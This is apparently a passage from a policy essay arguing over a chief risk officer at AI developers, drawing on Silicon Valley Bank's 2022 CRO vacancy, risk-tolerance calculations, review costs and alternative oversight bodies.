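Many people at AI companies worry about catastrophic risk more than the public does, which casts some doubt on the idea that they underrate it. In the 2023 survey, company staff supported the 50 practices more strongly (1.54 on average) than academics (1.16) or people from civil society (1.36). AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) notes that developers may even overestimate how soon and how badly a technology will do harm if they ignore the obstacles to using it in society.

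But people who worry about a risk can still have reasons to act as if it were smaller. Company staff were less keen than other respondents on pausing training when a model shows dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9), and less keen than academics on notifying a government before deployment (0.5 against 1.5). Neither difference was statistically significant, but both practices would delay a company or limit its freedom.

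Campos and colleagues warn that leadership may hear only a small part of what it needs to know, because managers at each level have incentives to report good results. For example, if each of three levels of management passes on 70% of the worrying results it receives, the chief executive learns of about 34% of them.

Even a chief executive with perfect information would have a reason to spend too little on prevention, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The first premise therefore seems secure, though it is a claim about incentives, not carelessness.

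### Judging risk without a common measure

In the earlier bond desk example, the CRO objected that the bank could lose $54 million when its board had set a limit of $50 million. An AI developer's CRO would usually lack the unit of measurement, the data and the numerical limit needed to make such an objection.

There is no agreed unit for measuring harms as different as deaths, damaged infrastructure and the loss of control over an AI system. Campos and colleagues suggest describing the harm in words for now and putting a number only on its probability. For example, a company might accept no more than a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

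There are too few past events to check such an estimate. Four years would pass without a catastrophe about 66% of the time if the annual chance were 10%, and about 96% of the time if it were 1%. Four years without a catastrophe would therefore fit either estimate quite well, and most of that record would concern models weaker than the next one.

Most limits are also stated in words rather than numbers. Stelling and colleagues found that developers often use terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" to define the risk they will tolerate. US aviation regulators, by contrast, set a numerical limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

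Campos and colleagues try to close this gap by linking three quantities: the risk the company will tolerate, the model's capability, and the strength of its safeguards. Once a company has fixed two of them, the third follows. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose criminals make n serious attempts a year at a cyberattack that would cause $500 million in damage. Without safeguards, the model raises each attempt's chance of success by u, and the safeguards block a share s of that help. The expected number of extra successful attacks per year is:

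n × u × (1 − s)

If there are 20 attempted attacks a year, a model raises each one's chance of success by one percentage point, and the tolerance is 0.01 additional attacks a year, the safeguards must block 95% of the model's help. If a more capable model raises the chance by four points, they must block 98.75%.

The difficulty is estimating u. If experts' estimates range from 0.2 to 5 percentage points, the required share ranges from 75% to 99%, and a company in a hurry could choose an estimate that sets the requirement at a level its safeguards already meet. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking capabilities to risk in numbers "remains challenging".

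However, this uncertainty affects whoever makes the decision. A chief executive who approves the launch has implicitly accepted some value of u. A CRO could ask for the value, find out who estimated it, and object if it fell shortly before the launch. This takes much less knowledge than producing a better estimate. A CRO can therefore probably challenge faulty tests and weak reasoning, but will find it harder to show that a company's total risk is too high.

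### The vacancy at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed even though it could measure its risks in dollars, and it had gone most of 2022 without a chief risk officer. The order of events makes the case hard to interpret, although advocates of the role often treat such cases as a warning.

SVB served technology companies and their investors. Its deposits were large and mostly uninsured, and it had put much of the money into securities that lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it was selling securities and raising capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The table is based on *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure.

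| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | The chief executive signals that he will replace the CRO |
| March 2022 | The bank starts to remove its protection against rising interest rates |
| April 2022 | The CRO leaves the post; the bank changes an assumption, which makes its interest rate risk look smaller |
| May 2022 | Supervisors find the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit inadequate |
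| October 2022 | The bank changes its stress test, which cuts the cash it appears to need by about $13 billion |
| December 2022 | The search for a new CRO ends |

Fortune (2023) reported that SVB's outgoing CRO, Laura Izurieta, formally left in October. Her successor, Kim Olson, started on 27 December, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). Charles Elson, a retired professor of corporate governance, told the publication that a risk function without a CRO was like an aeroplane without a pilot. ThinkAdvisor added that an eight-month gap was not entirely unusual.

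The vacancy cannot explain the whole failure. The bank had exceeded one of its interest rate limits for years, and it began to remove its interest rate hedges while it still had a CRO. Supervisors and the bank had both concluded that she lacked the experience for a bank of that size. After she left, a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the function. The four main conclusions in the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concern the board, management, supervisors and weaker regulation, and do not mention the vacancy.

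The October change is the best evidence that the vacancy mattered. At the end of August, the bank's own test showed it would be about $18 billion short of cash in a 30-day crisis. In October, management removed much of that shortfall by changing the test's assumptions. An experienced CRO might have objected, but nobody can know whether the chief executive would have listened. The Federal Reserve staff who reviewed the failure had only about six weeks, and the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that they had the benefit of hindsight.

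The supervisors' findings about the period before the vacancy are more informative. They wrote in a letter dated 31 May 2022, later released by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California's financial regulator, CDFPI (2023), that the second line had too little authority or was failing to use it. Directors on the risk committee had never met privately with the CRO and relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the CRO's performance. Management's risk committees could only advise.

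The SVB case is therefore better evidence against having a weak CRO than against having no CRO. The third premise holds only for an officer with real powers and protection, so the conclusion should be only that appointing a CRO without them may achieve little.

The SVB case also suggests giving a CRO at an AI developer the power to veto changes to risk measures or thresholds while a model is under review. SVB twice responded to a bad measurement by changing how it measured. A developer could do this more easily, because it can reword a threshold that a model is about to cross.

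### Delay, small developers and blurred responsibility

Nobody has good figures for how much harm a CRO prevents. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk, although 75% of internal auditors in a large 2015 survey said their organisations used it. The studies of bank CROs described earlier had mixed results. It is easier to work out how much harm a CRO would have to prevent to justify the role.

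Suppose a developer releases nine models a year, a chief risk officer's review delays each release by four days, and each day of delay costs $5 million. The reviews then cost $180 million a year. If a disaster would do $50 billion of harm, the officer has to reduce its annual probability by 0.36 percentage points to justify that cost. But if the company itself would lose only $5 billion, it needs a reduction of 3.6 points to break even. The role could easily be worthwhile for society but lose the developer money, which is a reason to require it by law instead of relying on developers to adopt it voluntarily.

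Frequent releases make the delay more expensive, but developers can do much of the work earlier. Campos and colleagues propose that developers analyse the risks and set the thresholds before the final training run, leaving only the measurements and an open-ended search for unexpected dangers. If this cut the delay from four days to one, the cost in the example would fall to $45 million, and a reduction of 0.09 points would justify it for society.

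For a small developer, salaries may matter more than delay. A CRO and two assistants would make up 7.5% of a 40-person company, while 50 risk staff would make up only 1% of a company of 5,000. The small company could instead give the role part-time to a director or to a manager who does not build models, much as small insurers may combine key functions. But its models could still be dangerous, so the need for a full-time officer should depend on what the models can do as well as on the number of staff.

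Another drawback is confusion about who is responsible. Schuett quotes a common complaint about the three lines model: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Campos and colleagues' design largely avoids this problem because the CRO does not own the risks. If a biology filter fails, the register shows which manager was responsible for it. The problem is more serious where a risk officer also approves launches.

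### Four alternatives

Critics of the bank model can accept that AI developers need more oversight and still prefer to get it in another way.

| Alternative | What it can do that a CRO cannot | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff in every product team | Change a design while building it | Comparing risks across the company |
| Outside evaluators | Give the public an opinion from people the company does not employ | Following decisions from day to day |
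| A stronger board | Overrule or replace the chief executive | Finding problems that managers do not report |
| A regulator | Hold all competitors to the same limit | Reacting within days to a new test result |

The case for building safety into each team is partly about culture. People several levels below senior management create and notice much of the risk, as Campos and colleagues point out, so a company needs them to speak up. They cite aviation, where a "just culture" protects staff who report problems. A CRO can't notice everything these people see, but could be someone for an engineer to tell when a manager dismisses a warning.

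Respondents to the 2023 survey supported outside evaluators much more strongly than a CRO. Evaluators can establish what a model can do, but someone inside the developer has to act on the result. An internal audit team could follow up, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) adds that it could receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett also warns that senior management can capture such a team and that its value depends on the skill of individual auditors. SVB's auditors left the bank's weak second line out of their plans for 2020 and 2021.

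In September 2026, OpenAI added Paul Christiano to its board. He is a researcher who helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), reported that he would join the Safety and Security Committee, which it described as having the final say on new models. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company's leadership decides and the board can reverse the decision, so "final say" may refer to the power to reverse.

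Christiano said when he joined that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director with his expertise can question a test result that most directors would have to accept. But directors still depend on the information that reaches them. SVB's board had left one measure of interest rate risk out of its statement of risk appetite, and the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew the bank had exceeded its limit on that measure for years.

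A regulator could remove the fear that a careful company will lose to a careless one. Campos and colleagues think regulators should, in principle, set the level of risk that society will tolerate, as they do in aviation. But supervision can be slow even when supervisors have legal powers and access to a company's records, as they did at SVB. They rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 despite repeated signs of weakness. They later planned to lower its rating for interest rate risk, but the bank failed before they had finished the downgrade.

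A regulator also needs capable people inside the company to carry out its demands. In May 2022, SVB's supervisors gave the bank until the end of August to write a plan for repairing its risk management, but the bank had no CRO to lead the work.
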